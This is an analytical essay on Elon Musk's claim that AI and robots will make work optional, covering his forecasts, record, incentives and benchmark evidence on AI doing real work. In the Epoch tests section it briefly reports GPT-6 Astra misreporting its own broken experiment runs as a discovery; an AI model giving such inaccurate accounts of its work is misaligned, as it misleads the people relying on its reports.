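# Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will make jobs optional

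## What Musk said in October 2026 and what it assumes

Elon Musk predicts that artificial intelligence and robots will eventually do most or all of the work people now do for pay, and that having a job will then be optional. He also promises that everyone will have a high income whether or not they work. He has made versions of both claims since 2023, and the media covered them again in October 2026.

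Musk runs Tesla, which makes electric cars and is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot (one shaped roughly like a person and meant to work in places built for people). He also runs the rocket company SpaceX and has merged his AI developer, xAI, into it. His companies hope to sell both the AI and the robots that the prediction depends on, so he has inside knowledge of them and a financial interest in being believed.

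### The October statements

The claim about jobs appears in Deshbandhu's *एलन मस्क का बड़ा दावा* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report of 30 October. According to its headline, in translation, AI and robots will do all of people's work and having a job will become just an option. In the more modest summary under the headline, machines will in time be able to do physical labour and many office tasks. Both lines paraphrase Musk. The difference between them matters because employers would still need people for any work machines couldn't do.

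Deshbandhu places the remark at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast. But Musk spoke there by video link in mid-September, so 30 October may be only the date of the report, and the date of the remark is uncertain. Old material was circulating that month, including IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Desk Jobs 'Like Lightning' in Resurfaced Clip* (2026), which came out on 22 October. Musk had also given the All-In hosts a long interview a year earlier, which is available in The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast*.

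Musk's conversation with Walter Isaacson, who published a biography of him in 2023, has a firmer date: it was broadcast on 20 October as the first episode of the podcast *The Builders*. Two detailed accounts are 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese version from the news site Huxiu, and InternetUA's *Без грошей і роботи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. Neither is a verbatim transcript, so their substance is more reliable than their exact wording, but they agree on the main numbers and examples. According to InternetUA, Musk again said that work would become optional because robots would do everything better than people.

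Musk distinguished AI that only handles information from AI that has a robot's body. He estimated that the first kind, however intelligent, would raise the world's output of goods and services by 20 to 30%, or about $30 trillion a year. He compared it to whales and dolphins, which have large brains but no hands, and so can do little to change the physical world. The second kind can manufacture, assemble and carry things, and he sees no clear limit to how much it could raise output. He thinks the economy could reach a million times its present size if robots also worked in space and built a launcher on the Moon to throw material off its surface.

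If $30 trillion is 20 to 30% of world output, then world output is between $100 trillion and $150 trillion, which is about right, so the smaller estimate is at least consistent. But an economy growing at 3% a year adds 25% in under eight years. By Musk's own figures, AI without robots is worth less than a decade of ordinary growth. That is a lot of money but nowhere near enough to let everyone stop working, so his prediction about jobs depends on the robots.

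A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, or some 470 years of growth at 3% a year. Since it depends on industry in space, it has little bearing on whether anyone now alive can give up a job. That depends on how much robots could add on Earth. In the Chinese version, Musk calls that growth exponential, which doesn't specify how large it would be.

He applied the same reasoning to the US national debt. Musk led DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, in 2025, and he told Isaacson that it had proved there was "no way we were gonna solve the deficit from within the government". The only way to solve the debt, he said, "is with AI and robots". Both quotations come from *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026). *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (Stan, 2026) notes that he had made the same argument the previous December.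 His reasons are political. He said that almost nobody in authority wants to spend less, and in the Chinese version he adds that every wasteful item has a group ready to fight for it, while the gains from cutting it are small and slow to arrive. Interest on the debt, he said, already exceeds the military budget. He has given up on reducing the debt and wants to grow the economy that has to support it.

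Growth does make a given debt easier to bear, and Musk is not alone in hoping for it. *马斯克：美债问题只能靠AI和机器人解决* (虎嗅网, 2026), a report on the same interview, compares him with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has said that the United States could grow its way out of the problem at 3% a year. But the report adds that the Congressional Budget Office expects a deficit of $1.9 trillion in fiscal 2026, and that if AI mainly replaces workers and raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital, the new wealth may not turn into tax revenue. The federal government now raises much of its money from wages, so for robots to pay off the debt, it would have to tax the robots' owners.

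### Unneeded labour and optional work

In this debate, *unneeded labour* is easily confused with *optional work*. Labour is unneeded when machines can produce everything without people. Work is optional when a person can live well without a job, and takes one only if they want to. Machines' ability to produce everything does not by itself give anyone an income to live on, so labour could become unneeded without work becoming optional.

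Optional work and full automation can each exist without the other. Today, a retired teacher with a good pension can choose whether to work, although schools still need teachers. In a fully automated economy, a former driver with no savings or benefits would have no job and no way to pay the rent.

Musk's examples are all of people whose income is already secure. He told Isaacson that retired people seem happy enough without work, and he compared the work of the future to gardening, where some people who could buy vegetables in a shop grow their own tomatoes and cook them for friends because they enjoy it. Retired people have pensions or savings, and the gardener can afford to buy vegetables. The examples are relevant to whether people would enjoy life without jobs, but they assume that somebody is paying for it.

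A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines may take over some of them and leave the others. At a White House meeting on 29 September, Musk recalled the buildings full of people who once calculated interest for banks, work that a laptop with a spreadsheet now does. Their job disappeared because it consisted almost entirely of calculation, whereas engineers still have jobs because calculation was only one of their many tasks. Musk offered the story as a reason not to fear mass unemployment, and according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：AI不会让大家失业 反而实现全民高收入* (2026), a Chinese report of the meeting, he added that demand for human labour would stay strong during the transition. Strong demand during the transition is compatible with work becoming optional later. But the spreadsheet is a poor model for that later stage, because the people it displaced could move to tasks that machines couldn't do, and Musk predicts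 that such tasks will run out.

A *universal basic income* (UBI) is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, usually meant to cover basic needs. Musk speaks instead of a *universal high income* (UHI), a payment or entitlement for everyone that is large enough for a high standard of living. A country could pay a small basic income out of its current economy, but Musk's high income would require a large rise in output.

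### The argument in five steps

Musk does not set out his prediction as a formal argument, but it needs all of the following.

1. AI can do the work that people now do at a computer. In the resurfaced clip, Musk expects this to happen quickly, with skilled trades holding out for longer.
2. Robots can do physical work. Musk has said that Tesla's robot could become "a generalized substitute for human labor over time", the line that heads TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Elon Musk*. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk*, a hostile account, mentions laundry and babysitting among the chores he has promised.
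3. Companies can build and run both cheaply, and in enormous numbers. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*, reports the scale he has in mind: a billion humanoid robots, producing more than all of humanity within a decade.
4. Output rises enormously as a result.
5. People receive that output without earning wages.

A robot industry can hire people for years before its products are good enough to replace them, so there need not be the contradiction that Phillips sees between the billion robots and the jobs Musk has promised in Texas to build them. The hiring does show that step 3 is a large industrial project that needs human labour until quite late.

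Musk's version of step 5 is a universal high income. High output makes such an income affordable, but better robots alone do not create it, because who receives the output depends on property, law and politics.

A small example shows the gap. On an island of 100 people, 90 work for $60,000 a year each, and the other ten own the farms, workshops and boats. The island produces $10 million in goods and services a year. The workers receive $5.4 million of this and the owners $4.6 million. Then the owners buy robots that can do every task on the island, and output rises tenfold, to $100 million at the old prices. Steps 1 to 4 have now fully come true, but the owners have no reason to keep paying wages. The 90 workers are jobless without being free, because they have no income, even though the island produces $1 million per person.

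In a second version of the island, the robots and the output are the same, but a rule requires the owners to hand over a fifth of the output, which is divided equally among all 100 residents. Each person gets $200,000 a year, more than three times the old wage, and the owners still keep $80 million between them. Anyone who likes fishing can keep fishing.

However cheap goods became in such an economy, a person with no income and no savings could not buy them, so an owner or a government would have to decide to provide them for free. Musk relies on the idea that goods would be so cheap that income would hardly matter. In both accounts of the Isaacson interview, he expects that supplying any good or service will become trivial. Low prices would help anyone who has some money. If prices fell by nine-tenths, $10,000 in savings would buy what $100,000 buys now.

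The owners don't need the other ninety as customers either. They can trade among themselves, or set the robots to building more robots. When Isaacson raised the concentration of wealth, Musk replied that one person can consume only so much, and that a fortune beyond that point is a power to direct capital. He is probably right about consumption, so the owners would have a great deal to spare, but that doesn't mean the surplus would reach anyone else. In the Chinese version, Musk explains that he keeps voting control of his companies to protect long and risky projects such as interplanetary transport. An economy that builds launchers on the Moon could use up almost any surplus.

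The same question already arises inside a single firm. *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟* (席, 2026), a commentary on an interview Musk gave in July, describes an imagined company that once needed ten people for a piece of work and now needs one, who manages several AI agents. The nine saved wages could go to customers as lower prices or to the remaining employee as higher pay. More often, 席 argues, they go first into profits and the share price. No measurement supports that judgement, and testing it would require tracking who receives the savings.

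A reporter put the point to Musk more bluntly at the White House in late September (transcribed on Substack by Sri, 2026). Musk had said that with robots and superintelligence, everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone in the room, himself included, and asked whether that wouldn't be wonderful. "Not if they haven't got a job," the reporter said. Musk answered that jobs have always changed, and returned to his example of buildings full of people doing sums. He was explaining why there would be other work to do, but he didn't say how people without work would pay for medical care.

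## How his prediction has changed since 2023

In 2023, Musk told Britain's prime minister that a time would come when nobody needed a job. He still holds that view, although his answer to the White House reporter, that jobs have always changed, was much milder. Since 2023 he has attached dates to the prediction and put more emphasis on robots. He also now expects money to disappear in the next ten years rather than in the distant future.

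| Date | Occasion | Prediction | When | Probability or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Conversation with Rishi Sunak | No job will be needed | No date | None |
| May 2024 | VivaTech, Paris | Any job will be optional | "Long term" | "Benign scenario", about 80% likely |
| October 2025 | Post on X | AI and robots will replace all jobs | No date | None |
| 19 November 2025 | US-Saudi Investment Forum | Work will be optional | 10 to 20 years | Will take "a lot of work" |
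| 30 November 2025 | Nikhil Kamath's podcast | Work will be optional, like a hobby | Under 20 years, perhaps 10 or 15 | If AI and robotics keep advancing |
| January 2026 | Davos | More robots than people, and no work that has to be done | No date | "Benign scenario" |
| July 2026 | Reply to Chamath Palihapitiya | Work will be optional | None reported | None reported |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | Abundance for all; work "eventually" optional | 2036 for abundance | "Most likely", barring world war |
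| 29 September 2026 | White House | Jobs will change; universal high income | No date | "By far" the most likely outcome |
| 20 October 2026 | Interview with Walter Isaacson | Work will be optional | None reported | None reported |

### The dates

Musk connected AI with a universal income before 2023. *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023) cites a 2018 post in which he wrote that a universal income would be necessary over time if AI took over most human jobs. He said much the same in 2021, when he announced that Tesla was working on a robot. At that stage, the income was meant to help people who had lost their work.

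By 2 November 2023, when Musk spoke to Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, he was describing this future as something to look forward to. He said AI would be a "magic genie" that could do everything, and that people could still take a job for personal satisfaction. He predicted a universal high income but didn't explain how it would differ from a universal basic income. He said it was hard to tell when this would happen.

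In May 2024, Musk attached a probability to his prediction. Speaking by video to VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, he said there was about an 80% chance of a "benign scenario" in which probably none of us would have a job. If AI went wrong, he said, humanity would be in "deep trouble". Pringle (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’*, notes that he again gave no date. The 80% is therefore his confidence that advanced AI will turn out well at some point, not the chance that work will be optional by 2035 or 2045. Without a date, the estimate can't be proved wrong by waiting.

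By late 2025 he was giving a timeframe. In October he posted on X that AI and robots would replace all jobs and that working would be optional, like growing your own vegetables. On 19 November he repeated the comparison at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington and said that it would take 10 to 20 years, or until 2035 to 2045, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*. He added that it would take "a lot of work to get to that point", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*.

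Eleven days later he told Nikhil Kamath, an Indian investor with a podcast, that if AI and robotics continue to advance, work will be optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in only 10 or 15 (The Singju Post, 2025). He invited listeners to play the recording back in 20 years and see whether his prediction was ridiculous. This forecast is better than the one he made in Paris because it can be proved wrong.

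He was vaguer at Davos in January 2026, where he returned to the "benign scenario" but gave no date for it, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He said robots would outnumber people, and people would run out of things to ask them for. When Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, asked what purpose people would then have, Musk replied: "You can't have work that has to be done and amazing abundance for all." He reasoned that if some work has to be done and only some people can do it, the abundance won't reach everyone.

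Musk's version of optional work requires machines to do everything, which is a harder technical target than optional work needs. A country that still needed some workers could attract them with good pay and tax the robots' output to support everyone else.

Fink also asked him to look 10 or 20 years ahead. Musk said he didn't know what would happen in 10 years and talked about the next five instead.

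Six months later, in early July 2026, Musk said again on X that work would become optional, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Backs Chamath's Bold AI Thesis* (2026). He was replying to Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who had described a future in which cheap AI gives everyone access to expertise. Later that month, Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, in an interview that the most likely outcome was an age in which anyone can have anything they can think of. He was now willing to name a year, and in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of part of the interview, he proposes checking his prediction in 2036, barring something like a third world war.

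In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* (2026), Musk predicts abundance by 2036 and says money will be meaningless by then, but he says only that machines will "eventually" take over most jobs. He doesn't quite say that work will be optional within ten years. But it is hard to see who would need a job once money had lost its meaning, so the 2036 date has to cover optional work too. That date is at the early end of the range he gave in November.

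His view of money changed more. In November 2025 he said at the Washington forum that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough", and he told Kamath that it would disappear in the long term. He expected work to become optional first. By July 2026 he expected money to be irrelevant within a decade.

He has also begun to say how people might get the income. He offered no details in 2023 or 2024, but in April 2026 he proposed that the federal government send out checks. He also told The Economist that large-scale redistribution might be needed and that he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax". Vinod Khosla, another investor with a large stake in AI, responded to the interview by saying that money will stop mattering by 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

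In the same interview, Musk said that humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years because the gap between AI and people would be wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees. If he is right, voters and governments may not decide who receives the output. A universal high income would then depend on whether the AI systems chose to provide it, and Musk didn't explain why they would.

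### Whether jobs will change or disappear

On 29 September 2026, a journalist at the White House asked President Trump a question, which Trump passed to Musk. According to the Mexican report *Musk corrige sus palabras ante Trump y habla del futuro que traerá* (Vanguardia, 2026), Musk explained why advances in technology would not necessarily end work. That sounds like a retreat from what he had told The Economist two months earlier.

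Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, summarises Musk's answer as an evolution of roles rather than mass job loss, though Musk's own words were that "jobs are going to change". Citing Trump, he added that unemployment hadn't risen and that demand for workers was strong. But on the same occasion he called a universal high income by far the most likely outcome, and three weeks later he told Isaacson that work would be optional.

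The two positions are compatible if they describe different periods, which is how Hilotin (2026) interprets them in the Gulf News report *AI could usher in an ‘age of abundance’ for everyone*.

Suppose an economy has 100 million jobs, and each year machines take over 4 million jobs' worth of tasks. As long as people find another 4 million jobs' worth of tasks that machines can't do, employment stays at 100 million and jobs are merely changing. The later period begins when machines can do new tasks as soon as anyone thinks of them. Lost jobs are then no longer replaced, and at the same pace all 100 million are gone after 25 years.

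On this reading, low unemployment in 2026 is very weak evidence for or against Musk's prediction, because he would expect it before machines catch up with new tasks, and people who think machines will never catch up would expect it too.

Musk hasn't said when the first period ends, but by his own dates it would be short. If work becomes optional between 2035 and 2045, a bookkeeper who loses her job in 2028 and spends two years training for another occupation would have 5 to 15 years in it. She would need to know whether the high income will start before her second job ends, and pointing out that jobs have always changed does little to answer that.

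There is weak evidence that he worries about this. In *Elon Musk (Moonshots)*, a personal blog's summary of his January 2026 interview on the Moonshots podcast, he sounds more concerned about the next three to seven years than about the long run (kellychang2713, 2026). But the White House was not a good place to dwell on that worry, because he was standing beside a president who faced midterm elections in five weeks and had good reason to want voters to hear that their jobs were safe.

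### His record on self-driving cars

Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars are the best test of how reliable his dates are. Those forecasts also concern AI that acts in the physical world, his own company is developing the technology, and enough of the deadlines have passed to judge his accuracy.

In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without anyone touching the controls. Tesla never made the trip. Something close to what he forecast happened eight years late. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported crossing the country from Los Angeles to South Carolina, supervising the car from the driver's seat but never having to take over.

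Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Tesla gave its first paid robotaxi rides in June 2025 in Austin, Texas, using a small number of cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat.

Musk's short-range predictions were more accurate. In January 2025 he said that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would start in June with nobody in the cars. It did start in June, but with employees in the cars, and Tesla began to remove them only in January 2026. In July 2025 he said that the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year. At the end of the year Tesla offered rides only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Bay Area cars had human drivers.

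His latest deadline, the end of 2026, is near. At Davos he called self-driving "essentially a solved problem" and said that Tesla's robotaxis, then in a few cities, would be "very, very widespread" in the United States by then. He did not say how many cars or cities that meant, so he and his critics could easily disagree in January about whether he was right.

Musk has been right about where technology is heading more often than about when it will get there, and he has been least accurate about how fast a working product would spread. That is a problem for his forecast about jobs because, although one robot that can do a nurse's work would be a great achievement, work becomes optional only when there are enough robots to do nearly everyone's job.

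Correcting Musk's dates for his past lateness gives very different results depending on the method. Lichtenberg quotes an online commenter who thinks Musk is "often right in the end" but 10 to 15 years early, which would move optional work from 2035–2045 to 2045–2060. Adding only the five years by which the first robotaxis were late gives 2040–2050. But Musk expected to wait about a year for robotaxis and waited about six, and if his long forecasts are off by the same proportion, 10 to 20 years becomes 60 to 120. A few late cars are too little evidence to choose among these methods. AI is also far better now than when he made the early forecasts, so the problems that delayed the cars may take less time to solve in robots.

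Musk has also done things that many people thought impossible. The Economist credits him with pioneering the mass production of electric cars and sending reusable rockets into space, and he said at Davos that SpaceX had landed its boosters more than 500 times. That record is a good reason to take him seriously on whether someone can build a useful robot, but a much weaker reason to believe his prediction of a universal high income, because governments would have to provide it and he has no comparable record of predicting what they will do.

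His attitude to forecasting is another reason for caution. He ended the Davos conversation by advising people to err on the side of optimism, because it is better for quality of life to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". When Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. Choosing optimism for that reason may be sensible, but it doesn't produce accurate dates. He calls 2036 the most likely outcome, so I can't treat it as merely the earliest date he thinks possible.

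### What he stands to gain

In September 2025, Tesla proposed a pay award that could make Musk the world's first trillionaire (CNN, 2025). Shareholders approved it on 6 November, less than two weeks before he told the Washington forum that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years.

The award consists of Tesla shares in twelve portions. To earn each portion, Musk has to raise the company's market value to a set level, which reaches $8.5 trillion for the last one, and meet a target for products or profits. The product targets include delivering a million robots and having a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

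The targets for market value matter most here because a company's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn. Rogelberg reports that Musk wants the Optimus robot to account for 80% of Tesla's value. Investors who believe robots will soon do most of the world's work will pay more for Tesla shares today, so Musk can profit from the prediction well before anyone can check it.

The robot target is far below what the prediction would require. If each of a million robots did the work of three people, they would replace three million workers, less than 2% of the US workforce. Musk could therefore collect the whole award while almost everyone still needed a job. He has talked of a billion robots, a thousand times the target.

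Musk's financial interests extend beyond Tesla to SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026. SpaceX's value rose to $2.6 trillion within days and had fallen to $1.6 trillion by the time of the Economist interview, so his wealth there also depends heavily on expectations about the future. The Economist remarked that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

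None of this makes the prediction false. Musk may have built robots because he expected them to transform work, rather than making the prediction because he had robots to sell. He told Kamath that the change would happen with or without him, whether he liked it or not. He has also said that AI might kill everyone, an awkward claim for someone selling it, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

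Musk's financial stake does affect which of his claims we should accept on his word. He knows more than outsiders about what Tesla's robots will be able to do next year, but he also has a reason to exaggerate, so it makes sense to wait for the robots before accepting those claims. Other people can independently study whether machines could eventually do all paid work. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who doesn't sell robots, told Rogelberg that she also sees full automation as the future of labour. But she doubts that it will come in 10 to 20 years, because robots are still expensive and specialised and employers have adopted AI more slowly than people expected.

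## Whether AI can take over work done at a computer

Musk expects AI to take over computer work first, and soon. On the Moonshots podcast in January 2026, he said AI could already do "probably half or more" of the jobs that involve "anything short of shaping atoms" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, 2026). Shaping atoms means physical work, so his claim covers every job that consists of handling information.

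Around the start of September 2026, at a G20 ministerial meeting on innovation in North Carolina, Musk predicted that AI would reach "Stockfish level" at digital and software tasks within 12 to 18 months, which puts the deadline between September 2027 and March 2028. Stockfish is a chess program that no human can beat. The quote may not be exact because it comes from *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots*, a video summary that SmokingJoe (2026) reposted on a forum.

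The January claim is about whole jobs today, so it can be checked now. The September claim is about tasks, but its standard is very high. Stockfish beats people at chess almost every time. An AI that did an accountant's work properly half the time would be useful, but much less reliable than that.

### Measuring AI by the length of the task

The best-known measure of AI's ability to work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's four-step method.

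1. METR collects self-contained tasks with clear goals, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can score the results automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
3. It has an AI agent attempt each task six times.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the point where that chance is 50%.

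The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 96% of one-hour tasks, 80% of tasks of just under seven hours, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 20% of 108-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them. The AI usually works several times faster than a person would.

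GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly that length. METR found that it always succeeded at a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell which tasks were in which group would get more out of the model than the average suggests.

METR added longer tasks because its older ones were too short to measure the best models of 2026 reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

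### When AI could do a month's work

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 5.9 times 27 hours. That is 2.6 doublings, which take a little over nine months at the current rate. If the trend holds, a public model will complete half of all month-long tasks of this kind by about the end of August 2027. A year's work, about 2,000 hours, needs 6.2 doublings, and a model would reach that level in the autumn of 2028.

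AI would take longer to do these tasks reliably. With β at 1, as in the example, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is a quarter of its horizon, or two doublings behind. AI would then complete 80% of month-long tasks in spring 2028 and 99% of them in the second half of 2029. Musk's comparison with Stockfish implies a success rate close to 99%, so even on this fast trend, AI would miss his deadline for tasks that long.

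The calculation assumes the starting figure is right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the projected date for month-long tasks by about four months.

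It also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so models gained those doublings easily. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. This supports extrapolating from 27 hours, though the early part of the chart makes progress look easier than it now is.

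Nobody can be sure that the pace will hold, and forecasters have trouble even a year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from five, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess had been much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to her January guess, although it comes from a harder set of tasks.

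AI has already done some much longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to finish a programming task that METR and the research group Epoch AI estimate would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The task is from MirrorCode, their set of long programming tasks. The computing cost $251, according to Clark (2026), or about 40 cents to $3 for each estimated hour of human work. This one success shows how cheap AI labour can be on the tasks it can do, but it doesn't establish a 50% success rate.

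### Tests on real work

All these tasks have a clear goal and a way to check the answer. Epoch AI wanted to know how models would do without those advantages, so it tested them on its own employees' work. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders judged their work against the same list of requirements they would use for a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

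The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that involved judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then mistakenly reported the failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

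*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models given the test in November met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, however. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

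A score of zero out of 11 tasks makes AI look weaker than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, whose work is probably harder to automate than most office work.

OpenAI has better data on volume, since its researchers give real work to agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, estimates how often the agents succeed. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, they finished 35%, up from 13%. The rate also varied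 by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

METR's curve, drawn through the midpoints of those two bands, gives a rough time horizon for OpenAI's real work of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. AI's performance on real work seems to trail its performance on the clean tasks by about a year, and it is improving nearly as fast.

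Broader tests exist, but their results are older or less complete. GDPval, from OpenAI, draws its tasks from occupations that contribute heavily to the economy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong choice for tracking the best models, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. The paper's successor to GDPval, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it despite being weak at software engineering. GDPval's selection is better for testing Musk's claim, though, because "half or more" of computer jobs has to include many jobs in government offices and estate agencies, and GDPx leaves both industries out.

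The Remote Labor Index tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard, according to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues. That figure dates from the time of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about a twelfth of the best current model's, so it is a poor guide to what today's models could do.

A more recent test, ORGWorld, puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the organisation's rules still apply. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If each day is independent, a model that completes 69.6% of days would complete all five days of a working week only about 16% of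 the time.

### Why finishing tasks is not the same as doing a job

People often share METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR rejects that inference, explaining that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because its human testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same project for years might finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day, so an AI that matches the newcomer would replace only an hour of the experienced person's time.

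Much of what an experienced worker knows is not written down, such as why the company dropped its last supplier or which client hates surprises. AI could learn some of this from emails and meeting notes if the company recorded it there and let the AI read them.

Many jobs also lack a clear goal. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of its own staff's work, and its employees considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One cause is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success. This works well when a computer can recognise success immediately, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good.

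Somebody also has to check the AI's work. An AI might get a task that takes a person eight hours right half the time. If checking takes an hour and the person redoes the failures from scratch, the average time falls from eight hours to five. If checking takes four hours, the AI saves no time. At 90% success with an hour of checking, the average falls below two hours, but the employer still needs someone who could do the whole job, because nobody knows in advance which tasks the AI will get wrong.

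Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that occupied agents at OpenAI for four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People there also still decide what to research and whether to release a system, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Some of this human involvement has more to do with responsibility than ability. A company may want a named person to sign the accounts even when the AI makes fewer mistakes, because it can't sue or dismiss the AI.

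AI could take over jobs made up of short tasks well before it can manage a month-long project. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and by the same reasoning an insurance clerk who settles 20 claims a day is doing a series of short tasks. Today's time horizons are already far longer than any single claim takes. Whether AI can replace the clerk depends on how often it makes an expensive mistake and whether it can detect the unusual claims that it should pass to someone else.

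This evidence contradicts Musk's January claim if he meant whole jobs. The month after he made it, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. One researcher's job is a small sample, but much better models in November still couldn't meet the standard on the harder parts of Epoch's work. If Musk meant that AI could do half of the *tasks* in a typical computer job well enough to be useful, he may have been right.

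### How soon the gaps could close

The gaps are getting smaller. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff now rate the best models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. It says the model took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor took 75 and scored lower. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. But he adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*).

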